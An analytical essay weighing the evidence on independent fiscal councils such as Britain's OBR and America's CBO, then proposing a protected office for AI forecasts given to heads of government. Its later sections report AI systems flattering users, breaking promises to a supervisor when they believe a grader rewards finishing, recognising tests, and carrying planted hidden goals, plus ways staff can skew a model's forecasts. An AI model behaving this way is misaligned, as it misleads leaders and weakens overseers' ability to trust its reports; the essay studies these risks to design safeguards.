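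Frankel's favourite example is Chile, where the government must use forecasts from panels of independent experts. Chile's official forecasts were not overly optimistic on average, which Frankel credits to budget institutions created in 2000. However, the data start in 1977, so most of the years in that average came before the reform. Chile also saved much of its copper revenue between 2003 and 2008, which is better evidence for the panels but covers only one country during one boom.

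### Whether a council reduces the optimism

Fiscal rules can make the temptation worse. Euro-area governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Before the financial crisis, Frankel and Schreger found only one case of a euro-area government forecasting a breach two years ahead, although actual breaches were common. Governments already over the limit were the most optimistic. The optimistic bias in their one-year forecasts was larger by 1.7% of GDP than in those of countries outside the euro with similarly large deficits.

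Frankel and Schreger then compared countries with and without an independent body that published its own budget forecast. They report that such a body reduced the bias in euro-area countries by over 2% of GDP. That seems too high, because their calculation also links independent forecasters to about 1% of GDP more optimism outside the euro, and the two effects have to be added to compare one euro-area country with another. Adding them gives a reduction of about 1.3% of GDP for forecasts one year ahead and 1.5% for two years ahead, which is still large. For governments already over the 3% limit, Frankel and Schreger do add up all the effects, and the reductions are 2.7% and 2.8%.

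These governments still wrote their own forecasts, and none was legally required to use the independent one. So the result, if it holds, comes from the embarrassment a rival forecast can cause. The American record doesn't fit this well, though the White House had no 3% limit that its forecasts needed to appear to meet.

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, ran a stricter test on 27 EU countries. In the raw averages, governments with a council overestimated the budget balance less than governments without one, by a difference of about 0.7% of GDP. They then compared each country with itself before and after it had a council, adjusting for anything that affected all countries in the same year. The table shows the results for growth and for the primary balance, which is the budget balance before interest payments.

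| Estimated effect of having a council | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in growth forecasts | −0.34 | 0.29 |
| Mean absolute error in growth forecasts | +0.25 | 0.43 |
| Bias in budget forecasts | −0.74 | 0.53 |
| Mean absolute error in budget forecasts | −1.13 | 0.60 |

As a rough guide, an estimate should be about twice its standard error before anyone rules out chance. None of these four estimates quite meets that threshold. The effect on the accuracy of budget forecasts comes closest, and meets it when Beetsma and colleagues also control for short-term interest rates. At face value, this effect would remove about two-thirds of the average error. But Beetsma and colleagues' conclusion that councils seem "to eliminate optimistic biases" in budget forecasts is stronger than the figures justify.

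It makes sense that councils would affect budget forecasts more than growth forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues point out that banks and international bodies also forecast growth, so a finance ministry that strays too far from them looks odd. Far fewer outsiders can forecast tax revenue. An independent check is therefore most valuable where nobody else has an estimate, as will often be the case when a head of government asks an AI system questions in private.

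These studies are little help in choosing between particular protections. In slides from 2017, Beetsma presented estimates of how much smaller budget errors are for councils with various features: 0.57% of GDP for those with legal independence, 0.50% for those with a protected budget and 0.70% for those that monitor fiscal rules. The standard errors are nearly 0.2, so the differences between these figures could easily be due to chance, and most councils with one feature also have others. The 2018 paper also did not identify which features matter most. The case for a long term of office or a protected budget still depends mainly on what happened in countries such as Hungary and Canada.

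### The selection problem

The governments most willing to create an independent fiscal council may be the ones that need it least. For example, ten careful governments might make forecasts that are too optimistic by 0.5% of GDP, while ten careless ones are too optimistic by 2%. If only the careful governments create councils, and the councils have no effect, a researcher will still find that forecasts are less biased by 1.5% of GDP in countries with councils.

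Comparing each country with its own earlier record deals with this example, because the careful governments were already careful before they had councils. It does not help when a government becomes more careful and creates a council at the same time. A new finance minister determined to repair the public finances might make both changes within a month, as George Osborne arguably did in 2010.

Timing is another problem, because governments created about two-thirds of the 39 councils in the 2016 data after 2007, when many had just made the worst forecasts in their history. Their next forecasts would probably have been better even without a council. Controlling for the year removes improvement that all countries shared, but the countries with the worst errors had the most room to improve and probably felt the most pressure to create a council.

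The best available test would use countries that had little choice about setting up a council. European law pushed many governments to create one between 2011 and 2015, whether or not they had become more prudent. Beetsma and colleagues tried comparing these councils with those that countries had created on their own initiative, but had too few cases to find a reliable difference. Repeating the test with the additional years of data now available would be more useful than another simple comparison of countries with and without councils.

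### Britain's borrowing forecast for 2024–25

In its latest annual review, the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), the OBR examines its forecasts for the financial year 2024–25, when the government borrowed £152 billion. The OBR had forecast £85 billion in March 2023 and £87 billion in March 2024. Both forecasts were far too optimistic, but the OBR has to assume that the government will carry out its stated policies, and the government changed them. Adding up the OBR's figures for taxes and spending gives this breakdown:

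| Why borrowing was higher than forecast (£ billion) | March 2023 forecast | March 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and spending decisions after the forecast | +53 | +25 |
| Inflation, wages, interest rates and other economic changes | −28 | −2 |
| Changes in how statisticians classify items | +2 | +2 |
| Models, judgments and everything else | +39 | +40 |
| Total | +66 | +65 |

Most of the first miss came from later decisions, including cuts to National Insurance (a payroll tax) and higher spending by departments, for which it would be unfair to blame the OBR. But the table also shows that the error due to models and judgments was about £40 billion both times, so an extra year of information did not reduce it. In the March 2023 forecast, unexpectedly high inflation raised tax revenue, which offset much of this error in the total.

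Even larger errors can cancel out. In July 2020, early in the pandemic, the OBR's main scenario put borrowing in 2024–25 at £116 billion, which was closer to the actual figure than either later forecast. Yet it had underestimated spending by £216 billion and revenue by £180 billion. An auditor who checked only borrowing would have wrongly judged it the best forecast.

The OBR also compares itself with the median of outside forecasts made at about the same time:

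| | Outcome | OBR, one year ahead | Outsiders, one year ahead | OBR, two years ahead | Outsiders, two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2024 (%) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Inflation in 2024 (%) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Borrowing in 2024–25 (% of GDP) | 5.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The outsiders' forecasts were closer than the OBR's in four of the six comparisons. The median of a group is hard to beat because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, and outsiders may also assume that a government will break its spending plans. Still, the OBR's two-year inflation forecast was much worse than the outsiders'. Everyone was far too optimistic about borrowing, including people with no connection to the government, so the size of the OBR's error is poor evidence of political pressure on it.

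The annual review leads to improvements. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the OBR assumed that the wider effects of higher energy prices on wages and other prices would add 25% to their direct effect on inflation. It later concluded that the true figure was closer to 50% and changed its models. It also found a small but clear bias in its forecasts of revenue from the tax on insurance premiums, which had been consistently too low.

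The OBR is less convincing when it answers its critics. Some economists argued that it had underestimated how much the extra spending in the October 2024 Budget would raise growth. The OBR replies that it is unlikely to have underestimated the boost, because growth in 2025 was 1.4%, well below its forecast of 2%. But it also lists other possible reasons for the weak growth, including American trade policy. If those reduced growth by more than expected, growth could have fallen short of the forecast even if the spending raised it by more than the OBR thought. The OBR accepts that one year of data isn't enough to tell, and it would be better for somebody else to judge such disputes.

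### The American and Dutch records

Frankel cites a 2000 study in which Frendreis and Tatalovich found the White House's forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment less accurate than the CBO's. The CBO has long reported on its own accuracy, including in 2025, and its earlier reports generally found its economic forecasts about as good as those of the White House and private forecasters. The CBO's advantage in accuracy therefore seems small at best.

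The CBO can also be badly wrong. In 2001 the White House forecast budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, and Frankel blames such forecasts for America's failure to save during the following boom. But the CBO, though independent, had projected even more that January, at $5.6 trillion. Much of the projected surplus disappeared because of later tax cuts and spending, which a baseline under existing law leaves out, but the CBO's projection had also made them look affordable.

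Frankel cites work by Beetsma and others showing that the Dutch CPB's growth forecasts and the finance ministry's revenue forecasts were realistic, unlike those of many other EU countries. The researchers partly credit a budget system that ties spending to longer-term trends instead of each new forecast. Under that system the government gains less from an optimistic forecast, so the Dutch record can't show how much the CPB's independence contributed by itself.

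### Honest forecasters can repeat the same mistake

The OBR's most persistent error was about productivity, or output per hour worked. British productivity growth slowed sharply after the financial crisis, and the OBR kept forecasting a recovery that didn't come. In November 2025 it cut its forecast of annual productivity growth from 1.3% to 1%, which accounts for the £16 billion downgrade that caused trouble before that Budget.

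Political pressure isn't needed to explain this optimism, though a chancellor would have welcomed it. Productivity had previously grown faster for decades, and many economists outside government also expected it to recover. Independence removes a forecaster's political reason to be optimistic, but it does not correct a mistaken belief that most economists share. An AI system trained on the same economists' work might well make the same mistake, however carefully its office kept politicians away.

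Five consecutive errors in the same direction could serve as a simple alarm for bias. If a forecaster is unbiased and its errors are independent, the chance of such a run is only 1 in 16. Real errors are not independent, since a pandemic can throw off several forecasts at once, so a run of five shouldn't trigger an automatic correction. But the forecaster should have to explain publicly why its sixth forecast uses the same assumption as the previous five.

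### Evidence that councils change decisions

A council could produce better forecasts without changing the budget. Researchers looking for an effect on budgets have mostly studied whether governments keep their fiscal rules. Beetsma and colleagues found that compliance with deficit and spending limits was better by about 1% of GDP in countries with a council. They found no improvement for debt limits, which is unsurprising because debt depends on decades of earlier budgets. The link between councils and compliance weakened once they allowed for errors in the budget forecast, so they suggest that councils help mainly by making those forecasts more realistic. The weaker link could also be noise, since the sample had only 35 rules.

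Beetsma and colleagues also cite Debrun and Kinda (2017), who found that countries with councils had stronger budget balances but could not rule out that the stronger finances came first. A more recent IMF paper, *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin and colleagues, 2025), again links councils to better compliance with fiscal rules. It also finds that two-thirds of countries have revised their rules, and that deficits and debt remain well above the limits. If councils do improve compliance, they have not improved it enough to keep deficits and debt within those limits.

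The largest benefit claimed for the OBR is lower interest on government debt. In evidence to the Treasury Committee in February 2026, the Resolution Foundation wrote that effective fiscal rules monitored by an independent body reduce borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. It multiplied this by Britain's debt of roughly £3.1 trillion to get a saving of £37–55 billion a year.

The British government's debt interest came to about £106 billion in 2024–25, so the claim implies that without the present system the bill would eventually be between a third and a half higher. An increase that large would take many years, because the government would first have to replace its old debt with new, more expensive borrowing.

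The estimate also measures the combined effect of fiscal rules and the body that monitors them. The Foundation uses the figure in its summary to support bodies like the OBR, but Britain could abolish the OBR and keep its fiscal rules, so the effect of the OBR alone must be smaller. Acalin and colleagues, whose paper is one of the three sources for the estimate, link lower borrowing costs to strong mechanisms for correcting breaches of the rules, and fiscal councils to compliance with them.

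The selection problem is especially serious here because investors already charge governments they trust less interest, and those governments may also be more likely to adopt good rules and a council. An average across many countries is also a poor guide to Britain. Even after the 2022 mini-budget, British yields rose only about three-quarters of a percentage point more than American and German yields over three trading days. The OBR probably reduces the government's borrowing costs, but nobody has shown that it saves anything close to £37 billion a year.

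Some of the best evidence about how forecasts affect decisions may never become public. These studies don't include cases where a member of Congress drops an idea after an unfavorable confidential estimate from the CBO, or a chancellor abandons a tax cut after seeing the OBR's costing. A new forecasting office could record how each proposal changed after its estimate and publish the totals a few years later, without naming the people involved. Researchers could then measure the office's effect on decisions directly, at least for proposals that leaders were willing to show it.

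## How AI forecasts reach leaders and how they can be bent

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, and they do it in minutes. A president who wonders how a foreign population would react to a raid no longer has to wait for an intelligence agency, or even tell one that a raid is under discussion. This speed and privacy make AI forecasts attractive to leaders, but also make it much easier for leaders to get the answer they want from an AI than from a fiscal council.

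### How good AI forecasting is

In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems put probabilities on the same questions about future events. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was leading the summer contest with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had written only a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, and an AI won for the first time.

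Metaculus also runs a direct match between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, each side combining its forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
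| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is negligible: more than nine times in ten, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large between two equally good teams. But this result applies to a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points per question, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

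In July 2026 the research group behind a rival test, ForecastBench, also found that AI had probably caught up with "superforecasters", people chosen for their record of accurate predictions (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be settled with a sports database or climate record, and that the models may be copying prediction markets. The company has a commercial reason to object, but it is right that decision-makers seldom ask such questions.

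Leaders mostly ask what will happen if they do something. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists answering such conditional questions among the abilities that researchers still have to test. The answers are hard to test for the same reason that costings are. If a president calls off a raid, nobody finds out how it would have gone. AI therefore has its best record on questions that leaders rarely ask, and a biased answer to the questions they do ask could go unnoticed for years. Alexander also estimates that general chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems that win contests, so a leader who asks a chatbot gets a weaker forecaster than the one that won the Cup.

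### What leaders have asked AI so far

During a visit by Elon Musk to the Oval Office in December 2025, President Trump spent hours putting questions to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, according to an official who was in the room (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. A month later Trump ordered a raid to capture Maduro, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials recalled that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious", according to a *TIME* passage quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026).

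The evidence for this is thin. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out that the source is anonymous and that *TIME* printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) adds that there is no evidence that the chatbot's answer led to the raid.

Grok's forecast was also almost impossible to get wrong. It contained no number or date, and "many" people will celebrate the fall of nearly any unpopular ruler. It didn't cover who would govern Venezuela afterwards or how many people might die. Trump could have learned very little about Grok's accuracy from one vague success, though a human adviser who made the same forecast would probably have impressed him too.

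Other leaders and their aides have used AI for advice but, as far as anyone knows, not for forecasts. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. In November 2026 an aide asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Downing Street confirmed this after a newspaper published photographs, and said nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*).

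The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in its announcements. In June 2025 its prime minister promised that an AI system would advise the cabinet from January 2026, and in September 2026 he launched a "Cabinet AI Adviser" (Al Amir, in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). Its stated purpose is to support decisions and speed up the study of projects (TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*). The launch doesn't show that ministers read or follow the advice. There is slightly more evidence of use in Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, where the Executive Council held its first meeting with an AI platform on 17 September (The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026)).

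AI can also influence a leader who never uses a chatbot. In a letter to Trump, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) cite a CNN report about an intelligence assessment that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the assessment's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Protecting the AI system in a president's office would not prevent AI errors in human analysts' reports.

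The letter's two signatories, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, argue that Trump and his staff's chatbot questions and answers in their official work are presidential records that the law requires them to keep. Raskin and Garcia will be able to press this harder from January, when Democrats take control of the House and they are in line to chair the committees that would investigate.

### Choosing the model and writing its instructions

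A leader's staff can put one question to five models and pass on the answer they like best. The chancellor in Lydia Prieg's proposal could do much the same with a panel of nine economists, but each economist could publicly object, whereas a rejected model has no way to make its answer public.

Changing models can be sensible, since Wilson's results show that some bots are far better than others. But outsiders cannot tell whether a prime minister switched because the new model was more accurate or because the old one kept predicting failure. Switching also takes minutes, whereas replacing the OBR's chair took the British government months and needed the consent of MPs.

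Staff can also keep the model and change only its instructions. A chatbot normally receives hidden instructions before the user types anything, and small changes to them can have large effects. In July 2025, after Musk had complained about politically correct answers, Grok began praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed the failure partly on instructions that had encouraged the chatbot to offend people.

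The public found out within hours because Grok was posting on a social network and the posts were grotesque. A subtler instruction in a private system would be much harder to detect. If an aide instructed a prime minister's model to "give full weight to the benefits of decisive action", and its estimate of a policy's chance of success rose from 30% to 40%, the forecast would still look ordinary to the prime minister.

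British law forbids ministers to dictate the OBR's methods, but its staff also protect it. A minister who wanted a more optimistic forecast would have to ask an economist, who could refuse or report the request. Even the Treasury's mild requests to alter the OBR's text in 2014 left emails that eventually became public. An AI system's instructions have the advantage of being written down word for word, so an outsider could inspect them, but only if somebody keeps every version and grants access.

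### Choosing the evidence and the question

An AI system can search the internet, but the facts that matter most to a head of government are often secret, so it has to rely on what staff provide. Staff can change its forecast considerably without giving it anything false.

Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of success, and officials then receive four equally reliable reports. Two are encouraging, each twice as likely to appear if the policy will succeed as if it will fail. The other two are discouraging to the same degree. The reports cancel out, so the right forecast is still 30%. But if staff give the model only the two encouraging reports, the odds of success rise from 3:7 to 12:7. The right forecast on that evidence is 63%, and an auditor who checked the model's reasoning would find nothing wrong with it.

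An OBR economist who saw two encouraging reports might call a colleague in the department and ask what else had come in. The OBR can also demand information and say publicly when it doesn't get it. An AI model can be set up to list what it would need to know, but the list goes to the same staff who left information out.

A leader can also be selective in choosing the question. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture. He could have asked how likely it was that American troops would still be fighting there a year later. Both questions are reasonable, but the first was likely to have the more cheerful answer.

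Changes in wording seem to have little effect on accuracy. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tried 38 prompts on four models. Most hardly changed the models' accuracy, although telling them to use Bayesian reasoning made it worse. This is only limited evidence against bias, because a small push in a leader's favour barely affects accuracy. Researchers often score forecasts by their average squared error. On that measure, lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If a system's forecasts are well calibrated, adding five percentage points to all of them raises the score by just 0.0025, which an audit of accuracy alone could easily miss.

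Leaders also tend to reveal what they are hoping for, and AI models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. Aaron Fanous and colleagues measured it in 2025 by asking three leading models mathematical and medical questions and then disputing the answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. Usually they went from a wrong answer to the right one, but in about 15% of cases they went from a right answer to a wrong one. Newer models may be less sycophantic, but the questions in the experiment had known answers. Models may change a forecast more readily, because moving it from 30% to 40% contradicts no established fact.

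Also in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. These experiments were about personal conflicts, so the effect may not be the same size when a prime minister asks about sanctions. But they suggest that a leader who receives a sycophantic forecast is unlikely to complain about it.

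Human advisers also flatter leaders, and some have advanced their careers by doing so. But a CBO forecaster has a professional reputation among people who don't care what the president wants to hear, whereas only the leader sees a forecast that a model gives in a private conversation.

### Asking again until the answer improves

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different probability each time. Suppose that a model's answers to one question scatter around 30% in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Someone who asks once will get 30% on average. Someone who asks repeatedly and keeps only the highest answer will do much better:

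| Number of runs | Average of the highest answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 49% |
| 100 | 55% |

With 20 runs, there is also a 37% chance that at least one answer will be 50% or higher. An aide could then truthfully tell the prime minister that the system gave the policy at least an even chance of success.

The aide can bias the forecast without being dishonest. Suppose the aide finds the first answer too gloomy, sincerely believes the model misunderstood, and keeps asking until it gives a sensible-looking answer of 40% or more. That will take about six attempts on average, and the accepted answer will average 45%. Rewording the question each time would probably make the answers vary more, which would raise the highest one further.

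Repeated runs are also one of the best ways to improve a forecast, if someone uses all of them. The average of 20 independent runs would normally fall within about 4 points of 30%. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most of the winning bots combine several forecasts. So a log of 20 runs might reflect careful work or cheating, depending on whether the leader received the average or a run someone picked for its result.

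The Treasury can exploit random errors in a similar way, by picking the tax rises with the most favourable costings. But each costing takes analysts days or weeks, and the OBR sees the list. If a chancellor asked the OBR to redo the same forecast 20 times and publish the highest, the whole office would know, and probably the newspapers too. With an AI system, one person can do this in a few minutes without anyone else knowing.

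### Training a model on the leader's approval

All the methods so far leave the model unchanged. But a supplier could also train it by rewarding answers that the leader rates highly.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because the model had become overly flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. Many of the model's millions of users complained. A model trained on one prime minister's ratings would not have a large group of users who could notice and report the same problem.

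Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines the related question of whether a model trained this way learns to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader will reward. The two are usually the same, so watching the model can't show which it has learned.

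Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The second copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model followed only the leaders' preferences, the first copy should have kept its promise more often than the second.

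The opposite happened. The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of the same training run, broke the promise:

| | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points later. Højmark and colleagues also examined versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. Beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of these versions by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

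These results suggest that who grades an adviser matters a great deal. Training a model on the leader's approval could produce one that infers what the leader would like to hear, even when its instructions call for honesty. The results don't show that models on sale today would skew a forecast to please a president. OpenAI hadn't given these versions of o3 any safety training, the tasks involved code rather than predictions, and the increase varied between tests.

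A forecaster can instead be trained on outcomes, which don't depend on what a leader wants to hear. But outcomes are missing for the questions leaders ask most. A forecast of a policy's effects ten years from now can't be scored for a decade, if ever, whereas a leader's approval is available immediately.

A model might also detect a test for flattery. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where a newer model, GPT-5.5, interpreted the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. Human forecasters also behave better when they know an auditor is watching, but they usually can't tell an audit from normal work by the wording of a question.

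Human forecasters may be tempted to please a leader because they hope for a second term or a better job. An AI model has the advantage of having no next job to seek, but training it on the leader's approval would remove that advantage by creating a similar pressure to please.

### The supplier as an influence and a target

A government that uses a company's model also depends on the company, which can change the model's behaviour without telling anyone. House Judiciary Democrats worry that Musk has large business interests in China, where Tesla earned $4.7 billion between April and June 2026, about 17% of its revenue. China was one of Maduro's closest allies, so if those interests had influenced Grok, it should have made his capture sound less attractive. It seems more plausible that Grok would be influenced to make the capture sound more attractive, because a supplier sitting beside a president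 has good reason to want the president to enjoy the demonstration.

The US government can also put pressure on the supplier, as it did with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out what followed:

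| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the new terms |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the notice by email |
| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the decision by two votes to one |

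The appeals court's majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk. But in August a federal court in California, reviewing a parallel decision under another law, had ruled that the government unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that he expected the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings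 in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court grants a rehearing.

The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, and nobody has alleged that the department wanted different forecasts. But a supplier whose model kept predicting that a president's policy would fail would now have to consider how the government treated Anthropic. Even without an order, it could slightly soften the next version's forecasts in the name of balance to keep the contract.

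The department's concern is also reasonable. A government should worry if a company can quietly alter the system that advises it, just as it would if a foreign state could. But fixing this by giving the government full control of the model would also give the leader control of the forecast. Britain avoids this dilemma with the OBR because Parliament has a say in who runs it, whereas no comparable third party has a say over a commercial AI model.

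Anthropic could refuse publicly and go to court, which Claude could not have done. A model can decline a request or warn the user that a forecast is being distorted, but only the user sees the warning. When Treasury sources gave a misleading picture of the OBR's forecast in 2025, Richard Hughes wrote to the Treasury Committee to correct it. If a prime minister's office misquoted its AI system, someone else would have to notice and have the records to prove it.

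Replacing a model can be slow when it is built into other systems. The department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude for this reason, which gave Anthropic time to challenge the decision while people were still paying attention. A prime minister who consults a chatbot in a browser can switch models immediately. The old model's last unwelcome forecast might be 30%, the new model's first might be 45%, and only one or two people would know that the model had changed.

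## Setting up a protected office for AI forecasts

The US government already has a small body that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it has almost none of the protections that fiscal councils rely on. The center belongs to the Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by August the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which some people argue could bring the center more money and attention. An office that forecast the results of the president's own decisions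 would come under more pressure than one that tests companies' products, so it would need better protection.

### What others have proposed

Nobody seems to have published a complete design for a protected office for AI forecasts. The closest proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, calls for Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use, report to Congress and publish what it can. The Foundation points out that every organisation now able to test these models belongs to the executive, which also controls contracts, export licences and antitrust cases that matter to AI companies.

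The Foundation suggests the Government Accountability Office (GAO) as one possible home for the evaluator. That has looked less safe since November, when the president nominated one of his own budget officials to run the GAO. The *Tech FUTURES Act* (2026), a US bill, has the same weakness because it would create a technology assessment office inside the GAO, whose director the GAO's head would appoint in consultation with congressional committees. A politically balanced board doesn't guarantee an office's survival either. The Office of Technology Assessment had a board of a dozen legislators who approved its reports, and it produced about 750 of them in 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995.

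Other proposals each cover a single step. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for logs of all government AI use that would count as federal records. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a form on which researchers commit to a model and its instructions before an experiment. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) sketches an independent AI body and cites as a precedent Sweden's Lagrådet, a panel of senior judges who say publicly whether a proposed law is sound. They can't stop the law, but a government that ignores them has to explain why. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends giving leaders AI forecasts in crises and testing the forecasters in many fields to build a public record.

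The table combines these ideas with the record of independent fiscal bodies. No government has tried the whole procedure, and most of the detailed rules are inferences from what happened to the CBO, the OBR and similar bodies.

| Step | Fiscal model | Closest proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast listed decisions without waiting for a request | The OBR's duty since 2024 | None; inference |
| Let someone other than the leader appoint the head and approve changes to the model | The Treasury Committee's veto | Foundation for American Innovation, for a body that tests models |
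| Give the office a right to data | The OBR's legal right of access | None; inference |
| Register the question and the number of runs | None; inference | Vaccaro, for academic experiments |
| Log contacts | The OBR's contact log | Forethought, for all government AI use |
| Require a reply from the leader | Comply or explain | *Who Can Say No?*, for an independent AI body |
| Publish, with a delay for secret matters | The CBO's simultaneous release | Foundation for American Innovation, for test results |
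| Score the results | The OBR's annual review | *Superintelligence Strategy* |

### The duty to forecast

If an office forecasts only on request, a leader can avoid a forecast by not asking for one. That is why British law now requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to report on some large measures without being asked. The law setting up an AI office would list the decisions that need a forecast, such as using force abroad, imposing sanctions or closing schools in an epidemic.

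Leaders make these decisions without writing a budget, so the duty has to start from another document they can't avoid. Sanctions need a legal order, for example, and a military operation normally needs a written one. The official who drafts the order would send it to the office at once, and the leader could sign it only with the forecast attached. In a real emergency, the leader could sign first and receive the forecast within a day. The list of decisions that require a forecast should be short, because leaders would learn to ignore an office that forecast the effects of every minor regulation.

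The law must also specify which outcomes the office forecasts. One forecaster might judge an import ban by whether the other country gives in, and another by what happens to food prices at home. Frazier and Reddie argue in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (2026) that the public deserves a say over the values of the AI that governments buy. In a forecasting office, those values matter most in the choice of outcomes, so the legislature should make that choice before anyone knows which plan it will affect.

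### Who controls the model

A legislative committee with members from both sides would choose the head for a single long term, and the deputy would take over automatically if the post fell vacant. These protections are ordinary for fiscal councils. Unlike the OBR, an AI office also needs protection against someone replacing its main forecasting model, which could take only minutes.

The leader's staff should have no access to the model's instructions. The head of the office would propose any change to the model or its instructions, and a small board that doesn't answer to the leader would have to approve it. For the next three months, the office would run both the old and new versions on the same questions, so that anyone could check whether the new version gave more optimistic forecasts about the leader's plans.

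The board's auditors need access to the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training produces. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only if they had this access, and a team that could only question the model failed. The office should insist on this access when it buys a model, even if that rules out some suppliers.

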